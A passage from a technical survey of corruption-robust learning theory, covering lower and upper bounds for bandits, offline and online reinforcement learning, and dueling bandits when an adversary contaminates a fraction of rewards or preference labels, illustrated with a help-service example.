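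The learner can pick the higher share without knowing ε, but it needs a bound on ε to calculate these ranges. Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) prove in *CRIMED* that without a known bound below 1/2, no method can construct a useful confidence interval for an arm's true mean. The learner would have to allow for contamination arbitrarily close to one half, at which point any mean is possible.

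A bound on the contamination fraction ε that is slightly too low can be as bad as no bound. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study a learner that knows two candidate distributions exactly and has to decide which one produced the contaminated data. The standard robust test limits the influence of extreme observations by an amount that depends on ε. For a pair of distributions with three possible outcomes, they show that a test tuned to a slightly smaller ε than the true one becomes no better than random guessing as the number of samples grows. Slightly overestimating ε keeps the test valid but can greatly increase the number of samples it needs.

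Contamination also makes it harder to learn about arms that are far apart. Suppose A nearly always earns 1 and B nearly always earns 0. Without contamination, a learner needs hardly any tests of B. Basu and colleagues show that with contamination, a learner with low regret on every problem above the threshold must test B about

log T / [(1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε)]

times when T is large. For T = 1,000,000, this is about 8 tests at ε = 0.1 and 170 at ε = 0.4. (The paper asks for low regret on every problem, but no algorithm can achieve that below the threshold.)

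### Why the floor depends on the rewards

The threshold for yes-or-no ratings is a special case of a rule that covers all rewards. To make distributions P and Q look the same, the adversary needs a mixture that contains both (1 − ε)P and (1 − ε)Q, because it can't remove the genuine observations. The smallest curve that covers both has a total area of (1 − ε)(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between P and Q. This fits into a probability distribution, whose total is 1, exactly when

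TV ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

When rewards are 0 or 1, the total variation (TV) distance between two arms' reward distributions equals the gap between their means. For other rewards, the lower bound depends on how far apart the means of two distributions can be at a given TV distance.

Take rewards that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can hide a gap of 0.279, for instance between arms centred at 0 and 0.279. The observed distribution is 0.9 times whichever curve is higher at each point, so it follows the left curve up to the midpoint and the right curve after that. Agrawal and colleagues give this construction and show that arms are indistinguishable up to a gap of

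2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve. For small ε, this is about 2.5ε. The contamination that hides the gap best consists of ordinary-looking rewards on the far side of the midpoint, with no unusual outliers.

Outliers defeat a learner that relies on averages. In one experiment, three arms have means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 1% contamination. The contaminated rewards centre on 10 for the two worse arms and on −20 for the best one. The observed means become about 0.89, 0.99 and 0.79, so the best arm looks worst. Over 10,000 rounds, a standard algorithm has linear regret, while the researchers' median-based algorithm has logarithmic regret. The true gaps are at least 0.1, well above the floor of about 0.013 in this case.

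The floor is much higher when the learner knows only that the variance is bounded. Suppose B's reward is always 0, and A's is 10 about 1.01% of the time and 0 otherwise, so A has a mean of 0.101 and a standard deviation of 1. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can set all of A's contaminated rewards to 0 and all of B's to 10. Both arms then give 10 exactly 1% of the time, and the learner can't tell them apart. If B also had a 1.01% chance of giving −10, the adversary could hide a gap of 0.202, the largest possible at this standard deviation.

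The square root arises because a reward that occurs with probability ε can be as large as about σ/√ε without making the standard deviation exceed σ. A reward of that size contributes about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε to the mean. Rewards restricted to between 0 and 1 cannot be that large.

The table shows the largest gap that random contamination can hide.

| ε | Yes-or-no ratings | Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | Any rewards with standard deviation at most 1 |
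|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | any gap | any gap | any gap |

Reducing contamination from 10% to 0.1% lowers the first two floors about a hundredfold, but the last only about elevenfold.

Learners can achieve the √ε rate. Maity and Mitra, whose matching lower bound appeared earlier, adapt a trimmed mean. It uses half of the data to set two cut-offs, then averages the observations in the other half that fall between them. After n observations, its error is at most a constant times σ(√ε + √(log(8/δ)/n)), with probability 1 − δ. More data reduces only the second term.

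Real data can have both heavy tails and contamination. Basu and colleagues give the example of a beekeeper who compares mite treatments by counting dead mites by hand. In one published dataset, the average count was about 100 and the reported standard deviation was above 200, while a Poisson model would predict 10. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this spread came from counting errors rather than real variation, so a learner in this position can't safely assume the lower floor.

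### When the adversary selects what to replace

So far, the adversary has controlled a random subset of the observations. An adversary that can choose which observations to control does more damage, because it doesn't waste replacements on ratings that already suit it. When A's true share is 0.7, 30% of the ratings that random contamination replaces with zeros are already zero.

An adversary that selects which rewards to corrupt can lower A's share and raise B's by the full ε each, so it can hide any gap up to 2ε. At ε = 0.1, it can move both 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6, while random contamination at the same rate leaves the two arms distinguishable. Compared with random contamination, selection raises the largest gap that can be hidden from 0.0101 to 0.02 at ε = 0.01, and from 0.111 to 0.2 at ε = 0.1. In both cases this threshold reaches 1 at ε = 1/2, so the breakdown point is the same.

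Altschuler and colleagues find a similar difference for medians. With 10% contamination, an adversary that corrupts randomly chosen rewards can move the observed median to about the 56th percentile of the true distribution, while one that chooses which rewards to corrupt can move it to the 60th. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1, the first adversary can hide a gap of up to 0.28 between two arms' true medians, and the second can hide a gap of up to 0.51.

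The same two expressions appear in classification, where the learner predicts labels from examples. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the lowest error a deterministic rule can guarantee is ε/(1 − ε) if the adversary corrupts a random subset of the examples, and 2ε if it chooses the subset. They call the first kind of adversary "malicious", whereas Altschuler and colleagues use that word for the second.

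Knowing future rewards helps an adversary much less than choosing which observations to contaminate. Altschuler and colleagues also consider an adversary that knows all past and future rewards but can't make that choice. Learners need the same order of samples against it as against one that plans everything in advance. In the two-distribution problem, Vallinayagam and colleagues show that any task solvable under random contamination at rate 2ε is also solvable under selected contamination at rate ε, with at most a constant factor more samples. The factor of 2 in the rate can't be reduced in general. Letting the adversary see the whole dataset first has no more effect than slightly increasing ε.

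These thresholds assume that the limit applies to each arm separately. If the adversary can alter any 10% of all ratings, it can concentrate on the arms that matter. Suppose a service shows five answers equally often. The adversary can ignore three of them and alter 25% of the ratings of each of the other two, making true shares of 0.9 and 0.4 both look like 0.65. It can therefore hide a gap of up to Kε, or 0.5 here, instead of 2ε = 0.2. The strong adversary adds the same factor K to regret.

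*Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (2020) studies best-arm identification with a total corruption budget C and a fixed number of rounds T. The precision a learner can achieve depends on the corruption per round, C/T, and possibly on the number of arms. Algorithms can find the exact best arm with a failure probability that falls exponentially in T when rewards are clean, but no algorithm can guarantee this under corruption.

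## Finding a good policy when a fraction of the data is contaminated

The learners so far choose their own actions, so they can collect more ratings for an answer whose quality is uncertain. An offline learner can't, because it has to choose a policy from a fixed dataset, such as last year's conversation logs. An adversary that controls 1% of the log can put all of its corrupted entries where the log has the least data.

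*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a dataset of N records, each with a state, action, reward and next state. The adversary inspects the whole dataset and replaces up to εN records with arbitrary ones. The learner then outputs a policy, and the loss is the gap in value between that policy and the best one per episode of H steps.

They assume that the transition probabilities and mean rewards are linear in d known features. An ordinary process with S states and A actions is the special case d = SA, with one feature for each state-action pair.

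### A floor that grows with the dimension

Zhang and colleagues prove that no offline learner can guarantee a loss below order dHε, even with unlimited data. This holds even if the learner chooses in advance how often each state-action pair appears in the dataset.

In one example, a help service has one state and 20 possible answers, so d = 20. Each conversation has ten turns, and the service may repeat an answer. The log has 100,000 records, and the adversary controls 1% of them.

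1. Some answer makes up at most 1/d of the log, which is 5,000 records here. Call it B, and call any other answer A.
2. In the first environment, A earns 1 with probability dε/2 = 0.1. All other answers earn 0.
3. The second environment is the same except that B earns 1 with probability dε = 0.2.
4. In the second environment, the log contains about 5,000 × 0.2 = 1,000 ones for B. The adversary changes them all to 0, and the log now looks as if it came from the first environment.
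5. A learner that settles on A loses 0.1 per turn in the second environment, or 1 per conversation out of a possible 10. A learner that settles on B loses the same amount in the first.

A learner that chooses between A and B by a coin toss loses 0.5 in each environment, so the lower bound that holds for every learner is 0.5. The number of ones is also random and can exceed 1,000 in nearly half of all logs. The theorem allows for this by stating its bound with probability 1/4. Lowering the two probabilities to 0.09 and 0.18 makes counts above 1,000 very rare and reduces the loss by only a tenth.

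The paper's proof covers larger processes by arranging the states in a tree. The learner spends up to about half the episode reaching a rewarding state, then collects the reward in every remaining step. The proof has a small gap, because it works only if the action in the least-sampled state-action pair keeps the learner in the same state. At least half the pairs in the tree have this property, so choosing only among them fixes the gap and weakens the bound by at most a factor of 2.

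The lower bound is larger when one good answer is hidden among many. Suppose the log contains all 20 answers equally often, and one of them, drawn at random, earns 1 with probability 0.2 while the rest earn nothing. After the adversary changes every 1 to a 0, all 100,000 logged rewards are zero, and the learner picks the good answer with probability 1/20. It loses 10 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 1.9 on average.

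With 100 answers, the good one can earn 1 every time. It makes up 1% of the log, so the adversary can erase all evidence of it, and the average loss is 9.9 out of 10. No useful guarantee is possible once d reaches 1/ε.

Robust mean estimation doesn't have this problem. When the data follow a multivariate Gaussian, known methods estimate the mean with an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)), regardless of dimension. Each data point carries information about every coordinate, so an adversary that replaces 1% of the points contaminates 1% of the evidence on each coordinate. A record in the log carries information about only one answer. The learner therefore faces d separate estimation problems, and the adversary can put all its corrupted records into one of them, raising the contamination there to dε.

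If every user rated all 20 answers, tampering with 1% of users would shift each average by at most 0.01. Choosing the answer with the highest average would then lose at most 0.02 per turn, or 0.2 per conversation.

### How coverage sets the floor

The damage depends on how well the dataset covers the least-sampled part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues measure this coverage with ξ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data, where φ is the feature vector of a state-action pair. With one feature per pair, ξ is the fraction of the data that comes from the least-sampled pair. ξ can't exceed 1/d, where d is the number of features.

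Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, using a regression method that tolerates outliers. With unlimited data, its loss is at most of order (σ + H)H²ε/ξ, where σ measures the noise in the rewards. When σ is at most H and coverage is the best possible (ξ = 1/d), this bound is of order H³dε, which matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H².

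That factor can make the bound uninformative in practice. For d = 20, H = 10 and ε = 1%, the bound is 200, but no policy can lose more than 10. Ignoring constants, the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.05%.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies offline learners that may use other models, such as neural networks. In this setting the adversary acts during data collection, so a corrupted step also changes the rest of that episode. The budget ζ is the total shift in value over n episodes, with rewards scaled so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1.

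With their coverage coefficient C, the average squared difference between any two candidate value functions f and f′ over the data must be at least C times the largest squared difference anywhere. If C is small, two candidates can agree on nearly all of the data and still differ greatly on some action. With one feature per pair, C is again the share of the data that comes from the least-sampled pair.

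For processes that are linear in known features, Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ζ/(nC) on the learned policy's suboptimality, even when the learner knows ζ. Suppose the adversary shifts values by a total of ζ = 50 over n = 10,000 conversations, an average of 0.005 per conversation. If the rarest action makes up 1/20 of the data (C = 1/20), the bound is of order 0.1. If it makes up 1/200, the bound is of order 1, the maximum reward for a conversation.

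Their algorithm for the more general models nearly matches this lower bound in the linear case when ζ is known. It gives less weight to unusual records, as the weighted regression of He and colleagues does for linear bandits. Offline, each weight depends on all the others, so the algorithm recomputes them until none changes by more than a factor of 2. If ζ is unknown, they suggest a setting that in effect assumes a corruption budget of about √n, which is 100 for 10,000 conversations.

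Many logs contain almost no data on some actions, which makes ξ and C useless. The learner can then at best compete with policies that the log covers. Zhang and colleagues measure a policy's coverage by κ. With one feature per state-action pair, κ is the largest ratio between how often the policy uses a pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If a policy always gives the same answer, and that answer makes up 5% of the log, κ is 20.

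Their pessimistic method for this case subtracts a penalty from each estimated value, with a larger penalty where data are scarce. The learner therefore avoids actions that look good only because of a few records. With unlimited data, the loss compared with any covered policy is at most of order H²d√(κε) if σ ≤ H. Reducing contamination from 1% to 0.01% lowers this upper bound tenfold and the lower bound a hundredfold.

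The square root comes from the penalty, which is of order H√(ε/ν) for a pair with share ν of the data. The penalty that Lykouris and colleagues use online is of order Hε/ν. At ε = 1% and ν = 5%, the factors multiplying H are 0.45 for the square-root penalty and 0.2 for the online one, so the online penalty is tighter. At ν = 0.1%, they are 3.2 and 10, so the square-root penalty is tighter. In a simulation with a million records, the online penalty stayed close to the largest possible error when coverage was good but grew rapidly as coverage worsened. The square-root penalty stayed bounded but was looser under good coverage. Zhang and colleagues concluded that neither is tight.

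Ye and colleagues get a loss that is linear in the amount of corruption, but they assume a weaker adversary. It can't falsify the recorded states and actions, and larger changes use up more of its budget.

A modern system may have more features than records, which makes any bound that grows with the number of features, d, useless. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner doesn't know which ones. When the data cover the best policy, the bound on its method's loss is of order H³√(κsε). On the same scale, the paper gives the earlier bound of Zhang and colleagues as H³√(dκε). With 10,000 features of which 20 matter, the new bound is about 22 times smaller.

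This doesn't contradict the lower bound of order dHε. In the proof of that bound, every state-action pair has its own feature, and each feature affects the transitions, so none is irrelevant.

Sparsity also required a different kind of algorithm. The penalty in value iteration has to hold at every state and action, whichever features turn out to matter, and allowing for every possible set of features makes it far too large. Tran and colleagues instead fix a policy, estimate its overall value, improve the policy and repeat. Only the overall value has to be an underestimate. The guarantee still depends on √ε, which worsens to ε^(1/4) with a faster regression method. Even then, one step searches over sets of features, which is slow when there are many.

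### Why an offline learner cannot adapt to an unknown ε

The pessimistic method needs to know ε or an upper bound on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this when the data cover only some policies. If a learner's loss goes to zero on clean data for every policy the data cover at all, then its loss on some contaminated problem is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4.

The proof needs only two answers and a single turn. Suppose a log of 100,000 ratings contains 1,000 for answer A, all of them 1, and 99,000 for answer B, half of them 1. Two histories could have produced it:

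- Nobody tampered with the log. A always earns 1 and B earns 0.5 on average.
- A always earns 0, and an adversary that controls 1% of the log changed every rating of A. B is the better answer.

A learner that does well on clean data has to choose A, because the log may be clean. It then loses 0.5 in the second history.

The adversary can mislead the learner without controlling all of A's ratings. If A makes up a share p of the log, the observed average for A can be 0.5 + ε/(2p) when the true average is 0.5 − ε/(2p). With ε = 1% and p = 5%, the observed average is 0.6 and the true average is 0.4, so choosing A based on the log loses 0.1.

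A learner that knows ε = 1% can choose B. B is the right choice in the second history, where nearly the whole log covers the best policy. In the first history, choosing B loses 0.5, but κ is 100 there, so a guarantee of order √(κε) allows a loss of 1. If ε is 0, the same guarantee allows no loss, and the learner has to choose A. The log is identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the log can choose B when ε is 1% and A when ε is 0.

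With full coverage, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues doesn't need ε as an input, provided its regression method doesn't either. In this example ξ is 1%, so a bound of order ε/ξ is 1, and a learner that treats the log as clean satisfies it in both histories. The impossibility result applies to stronger guarantees, which depend only on how well the data cover the good policy.

New data would settle the question. An online learner can show A in half of all rounds. An adversary that controls 1% of the rounds then controls at most 2% of A's ratings, so the average for A is off by at most 0.02. The learner doesn't need to know ε to run this test.

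This is consistent with the earlier result that a strong adversary with an unknown budget can force linear regret. The proof of that result relied on a learner that rarely tests an inferior action, because each test adds to its regret. Here only the final policy counts, so the learner can test inferior actions without penalty.

### Online learning with a contaminated share of episodes

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, studies online learning. Its strong adversary can replace the reward and the next state at any step in a fraction ε of the episodes. The paper discounts a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ instead of using a fixed horizon H, so 1/(1 − γ) replaces H.

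They prove that every learner has some problem on which, with probability at least 1/4, its final policy falls short of the optimal return by at least ε/(2(1 − γ)). The proof uses two processes that the adversary can make look the same to the learner. The bound is of order Hε, where H = 1/(1 − γ), with no factor of d. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1%, it is 0.05, out of a maximum return of 10.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether a lower bound of order Hε is the best possible. The ten-arm argument suggests that it is too low when there are many actions. Suppose one of 20 answers, drawn at random, has a 9% chance of earning a reward of 1 each time it is shown, and the others always earn 0. If the learner sees only zeros over 100,000 rounds, at least ten answers are shown no more than 10,000 times each. If the good answer is one of these, it produces about 900 ones at most, and an adversary that controls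 1,000 rounds can change them all to zeros. The learner therefore fails to identify the good answer with probability at least about 0.45, and each failure loses 0.09 per round. For a problem with a single step, the theorem's lower bound on the loss is 0.005.

The upper bounds use natural policy gradient, a method that repeatedly estimates the value of each action and shifts probability towards the better ones. Contaminating a fraction ε of the episodes adds a term of order ε to the mean squared error of these estimates. The loss grows with the square root of the mean squared error, so it is of order √ε.

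The guarantee relies on an exploration assumption that the learner can start episodes from a distribution covering the states the best policy visits. A help service would need to open test conversations at any point a good conversation might reach. For a process with finitely many states, the loss is then of order √(Aκε/(1 − γ)⁵), where A is the number of actions and κ measures how well the starting distribution covers those states. The number of states doesn't appear, and the learner doesn't need to know ε.

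The constants are again large. With five actions, κ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1%, the bound is about 71, while the maximum possible value is 10. With the other values unchanged, the bound becomes informative only when ε is below 0.02%.

Zhang and colleagues also treat two harder cases. If the adversary can inject rewards of any size, the algorithm filters out suspicious episodes before each regression. If no good starting distribution is available, the algorithm must explore on its own, and the best guarantee assumes that ε is known. The last two columns show only the factor that depends on ε.

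| False rewards | Good starting distribution | Must know ε | Loss | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bounded | yes | no | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| any size | yes | no | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| bounded | no | yes | d²ε^(1/7) | 0.52 | 0.27 |

In the last row, d = 20 multiplies the loss by 400. The loss would fall below 10 only if the adversary controlled fewer than one episode in 100 billion.

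The filtering method does much better in experiments than its bound suggests. On six simulated robot tasks with 1% contamination, the adversary reversed the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64. A standard policy gradient method failed on all six, while the filtered version did about as well as it did without an attack. On the hardest task, the standard method still worked when the multiplier was 4 or less, as expected from the result for bounded rewards. The experiments tested only one simple attack, so a better one might do more damage.

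**Q-learning.** Maity and Mitra study Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The earlier σ√ε floor on the error in these values becomes order σ√ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It holds even if the learner sees a reward for every state-action pair in every round, so limited coverage is not the only source of a floor.

An error in the values doesn't always lead to a worse policy, because the ranking of the actions is still correct if every value is too high by the same amount. But the bandit example with heavy tails also gives a lower bound on the policy's loss. With ε = 1% and a standard deviation of 1, the adversary can hide a gap of 0.2 between two answers. A service that must permanently choose one of them loses 0.1 per step on average over the two environments, or about 1 in total when γ = 0.9.

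Maity and Mitra's algorithm achieves the same √ε rate if it is given an upper bound on ε, but its error bound also contains a factor of 1/λ, where λ is the fraction of visits that go to the least-visited state-action pair. With 20 equally visited pairs, that factor is 20. They attribute it to the harm caused by poisoning the rarest pair. However, their adversary contaminates every pair's rewards at the same rate ε and can't concentrate on the rarest one, so the factor may be an artifact of the analysis.

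## Corrupted comparisons between options

Many systems ask users which of two answers they prefer instead of asking for a rating. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options, a and b, in each round and observes only which one the user prefers. Each option still has an underlying quality r, and a link function σ turns a difference in quality into a probability:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

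The link function σ increases with the difference, and σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, so two equally good options each win half the time. A common choice is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), under which an option that is better by 1 wins 73% of its duels.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a strong adversary that sees both options and the user's true answer, then decides whether to flip it. The budget C is the number of flips. Every flip has size 1, so counting corrupted rounds gives the same total as adding up the sizes of the alterations. Regret in round t is 2r(a*) − r(aₜ) − r(bₜ), the total amount by which the true qualities r of the two options aₜ and bₜ fall short of that of the best option a*.

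A learner that has found the best option can avoid further regret only by comparing that option with itself. Either copy is equally likely to win, so the result carries no information.

### How many flips erase a preference

Suppose users prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and something flips each label with probability η, whatever the label is. The observed share of votes for A is then

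(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2η)(p − 1/2).

Flipping therefore multiplies the distance from an even split by 1 − 2η. The number of comparisons needed to detect the preference grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)².

| Flip rate η | Observed share for A when p = 75% | Comparisons needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1 |
| 20% | 65% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 55% | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | no number is enough |
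| 60% | 45% | 25, if the learner knows to reverse the labels |

When labels are flipped at a rate of one half, the observed share is 50% for every p, so the labels carry no information. Above one half, the less popular answer wins most of the recorded comparisons. Consistent flipping at a known rate of 60% does no more damage than flipping at 40%, because the learner can reverse every label. But a learner that doesn't know the rate can't tell whether users prefer A 75% of the time and 60% of labels are flipped, or users prefer B 75% of the time and 40% are flipped. In both cases A wins 45% of the recorded comparisons. The learner has to assume that most labels are unflipped, or obtain some comparisons that it can trust.

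An adversary that sees the labels before choosing which to corrupt needs fewer of them than one that controls a random subset. If A wins p = 75% of comparisons with B, the first adversary can create an even split by flipping a third of A's wins, or 25% of all labels. The second needs to control a third of all labels. By always voting for B in that third, it reduces A's share to 0.75 × 2/3 = 50%.

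### Hiding the best option behind coin tosses

Di and colleagues adapt the construction that gives a lower bound of order dC for numerical rewards. There are d options, each with its own feature, and the link function is σ(x) = 1/2 + x for differences in quality x between −1/2 and 1/2. In environment i, option i has quality 1/4 and all others have quality 0. Option i therefore wins each duel against another option with probability 3/4, and in duels between any two other options, each wins with probability 1/2.

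1. Whenever a duel includes option i, the adversary replaces the answer with a fair coin toss. It stops after C such duels, so it never makes more than C flips.
2. Until it stops, the learner sees only fair coin tosses in every environment, so its choices can't depend on i.
3. In Cd/4 rounds, the learner fills Cd/2 places, two per duel. At most d/2 options can fill C places or more, so at least d/2 options have been in fewer than C duels.
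4. If option i is one of these, the adversary is still hiding it. Each place that went to another option has added 1/4 to the regret, for a total of at least C(d − 2)/8.

With d = 10 and C = 100, the learner has 500 places to fill over 250 rounds. At least five options each fill at most 99 of these places, and if one of those options is the best, regret is at least 401/4, or about 100. If the environment is drawn at random, one of them is the best with probability at least 1/2, even if the learner randomises and knows C.

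The coin toss flips half of the answers on average. Flipping one in three of option i's wins produces the same even split with half as many flips. An adversary with 100 flips can then cover 300 duels, and the flips will run out early in fewer than one in a thousand runs. This raises the regret in the example from about 100 to about 300.

For the term that doesn't depend on corruption, Di and colleagues use a separate family of problems and prove that regret is at least d√T/40. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so combining the two results gives a lower bound of order d√T + dC. This bound applies to the worse of the two families, and no single problem has to cause both losses.

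*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) proves a lower bound with the same dC term in a setting where answers can also arrive late. The delays add a term max{√(dΛ), dμ}, where Λ is the total delay an adversary may impose and μ is the average length of random delays. Withholding the answers from n consecutive rounds until the last of them ends uses about n²/2 of the total delay, so an adversary can leave the learner without feedback for on the order of √Λ rounds. A total delay of 20,000 is enough for about 200 rounds.

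### What a one-bit answer changes

A learner that sees an option rated 0.9 out of 1 can infer that no other option is much better. It can't infer this from duels, because a win shows only that the losing option was probably worse. Even after many duels between mediocre options, the learner doesn't know how much better an untested option might be.

The link function also determines how large a quality difference an adversary can hide with each flip. Let κ be the smallest slope of the link over the relevant range. If κ = 0.05, an option that is better by 1 wins only 55% of its duels, so an adversary can hide its lead by flipping 5% of the answers, or one in 20. With each flip, the adversary therefore hides a total quality difference of 20, or 1/κ. This is why the full lower bound of Di and colleagues is of order (d√T + dC)/κ.

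The proof scales all qualities by 1/κ and flattens the link to match, which leaves the answers unchanged and multiplies the regret by 1/κ. As printed, it scales the feature vectors beyond the model's maximum length of 1. Scaling the unknown vector θ instead avoids this, provided the model allows θ to have length 1/(4κ).

### The matching algorithm and the budget

Di and colleagues' algorithm, RCDB, fits θ by maximum likelihood and gives less weight to duels whose estimated outcomes are more uncertain, as He and colleagues' weighted regression does for ratings. It then picks the pair that maximizes the sum of the two options' estimated qualities and a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. When C is known, its regret is of order (d√T + dC)/κ up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound in d, T, C and κ.

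If C is unknown, the learner must use a guess G, as in the algorithm of He and colleagues, and the bound becomes (d√T + dG)/κ if C is at most G. Setting G to √T again keeps the uncorrupted rate, and by the general limit for unknown budgets, no algorithm with that rate can tolerate much more corruption.

With the sigmoid, 1/κ can be very large because the curve flattens at both ends. If B is the maximum length of θ, 1/κ is about 9.5 for B = 1 and 405 for B = 3. Di and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm that estimates the slope at each duel. Its regret is of order

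dB^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ).

The factor 1/κ no longer multiplies √T, but it still multiplies C. Di and colleagues explain that a strong adversary can wait for duels where the curve is flat. For example, an option that leads its opponent by 6 wins 99.75% of the time, and one that leads by 5 wins 99.33%. The adversary can make the first look like the second by flipping only about four results per thousand duels. Their lower bound uses a link with a constant slope, so it doesn't show that the corruption term must include this factor when the link is the sigmoid.

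The new fixed term is also large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for d = 5, B = 3 and C = 100, the second algorithm's bound becomes smaller than the first's only after about 350 million rounds. For B = 1, it becomes smaller after a few thousand rounds.

### A short list of options

With K separate options, the usual benchmark is the Condorcet winner, an option that beats each other option more than half the time. The gap Δ of any other option is the winner's probability of beating it minus 1/2.

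*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) gives an algorithm that doesn't need to know C. The adversary is weak because it chooses which comparisons to corrupt before the learner picks a pair. With high probability, the regret due to corruption is at most of order K²C/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap.

*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) reduces this to 2C, also without knowing C, though its bound is on the average regret. Two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm each pick one side of the duel, and the copy whose option loses receives a loss of 1, so the two losses always add up to 1. If the chosen options are a and b, and each copy had instead played a fixed option k against the other's choice, the expected losses would add up to 2 − P(k beats a) − P(k beats b). The difference between these sums is the total amount by which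 k would have outperformed a and b. Dueling regret is half that total, so it equals the average of the two copies' regrets. Each copy's opponent keeps changing, so the underlying algorithm has to handle adversarial as well as stochastic rewards.

Suppose there are ten options, all nine gaps are 0.1, C = 100 and T = 1,000,000. Regret can't exceed 100,000 on this scale. Saha and Gaillard's bound is about 6,300, of which 200 is due to corruption. In the older bound, the corruption term is 100,000 before constants, and the other terms exceed 400,000.

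The adversary can hide a gap of Δ by flipping a share Δ of the answers, so a loss of about C/2 is unavoidable here, by the two-arm argument.

Saha and Gaillard count the budget as for the weak adversary, so it includes every flip planned for a duel with the best option. In the example, hiding the best option from all nine rivals uses 0.9 flips per round on average, so 100 flips last about 111 rounds. A strong adversary's 100 flips last about 1,000 duels with the best option. Because of this difference, a regret of order C for K options doesn't contradict the dC bound of Di and colleagues.

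Saha and Gaillard also tested random flips at rates of 20% and 40% with ten options. Their algorithm had the lowest regret among those tested, but every algorithm did much worse than on clean data, as expected from the shrinking gaps.

One-bit answers don't necessarily worsen the rate when preferences change arbitrarily from round to round, since Saha and Gaillard's algorithm has average regret of at most 4√(KT) + 1 against the best fixed option. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2021) instead compares the learner with the Borda winner, the option that would win most often against a randomly chosen opponent. The best possible rate for this benchmark is K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, that is about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for √(KT). Learning is harder with the Borda benchmark because an option's score depends partly on how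 it does against poor opponents, and the learner has to show those opponents to measure it.

### Users who become more consistent

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) models users who misjudge their own preferences at first and improve with practice. The corruption shifts the perceived difference in quality before the link function is applied, instead of flipping the answer. In round t the shift is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1, so the total over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^ρ.

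Cheng and colleagues give a lower bound of order d · max{√T, T^ρ} that holds even when the errors fade over time and the learner knows ρ.

A one-dimensional example shows where T^ρ comes from. Suppose the service can set an answer's length a anywhere between −β and β, relative to the norm. The answer's quality is θa − a²/2, where θ = β if users like long answers and θ = −β if they like short ones. The adversary hides θ by adding −θ(a − a′) to the perceived difference in quality between lengths a and a′, a shift of at most 2β². With T = 10,000, ρ = 3/4 and a constant of 1, the limit on the shift decays over time but never falls below 0.1, so the adversary can use this attack with β² = 0.05 in every round. The two lengths the learner chooses in each round then have a combined loss of at least 0.05, averaged over the two kinds of users. Over all rounds, the loss is at least 500, which is half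 of T^ρ.

The factor d in the lower bound is less certain. The proof sketch uses a different corruption pattern for each of the d coordinates, but a single adversary has to hide all of them at once. With one adversary, the calculation above gives T^ρ without the d. The limit on the shift also applies to every pair the learner might pick, so the budget is of order T^ρ even when corruption is counted as it is for the weak adversary. For linear bandits with numerical rewards, Liu and colleagues achieve a corruption term of order √d · C under that count.

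Cheng and colleagues match their stated bound with RoSMID, an algorithm that compares the current option with a nearby variation and moves towards whichever wins. The algorithm requires ρ to set its step size, and they assume that quality is strongly concave, curving downwards around a single best option.

**Robustness through larger experiments.** When the amount of corruption is unknown and need not decay, Cheng and colleagues analyse a tuning parameter α, both for RoSMID and for dueling bandit gradient descent, an older method by Yue and Joachims. The older method compares the current option with a variation at a distance δ proportional to T^(−α). Its regret is at most of order √d · (T^(1−α) + T^(α+ρ)), where T^ρ is the total corruption. Without corruption, its regret is at least of order T^(1−α) on some problem.

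The table gives values for T = 1,000,000, leaving out constants and d. The last column gives the corruption level at which the guarantee becomes linear in T.

| Method | α | Regret without corruption, on some problem | Corruption tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.25 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| Gradient descent | 0.1 | 251,000 | 251,000 |
| RoSMID | 0.5 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| RoSMID | 0.8 | 63,100 | 251,000 |

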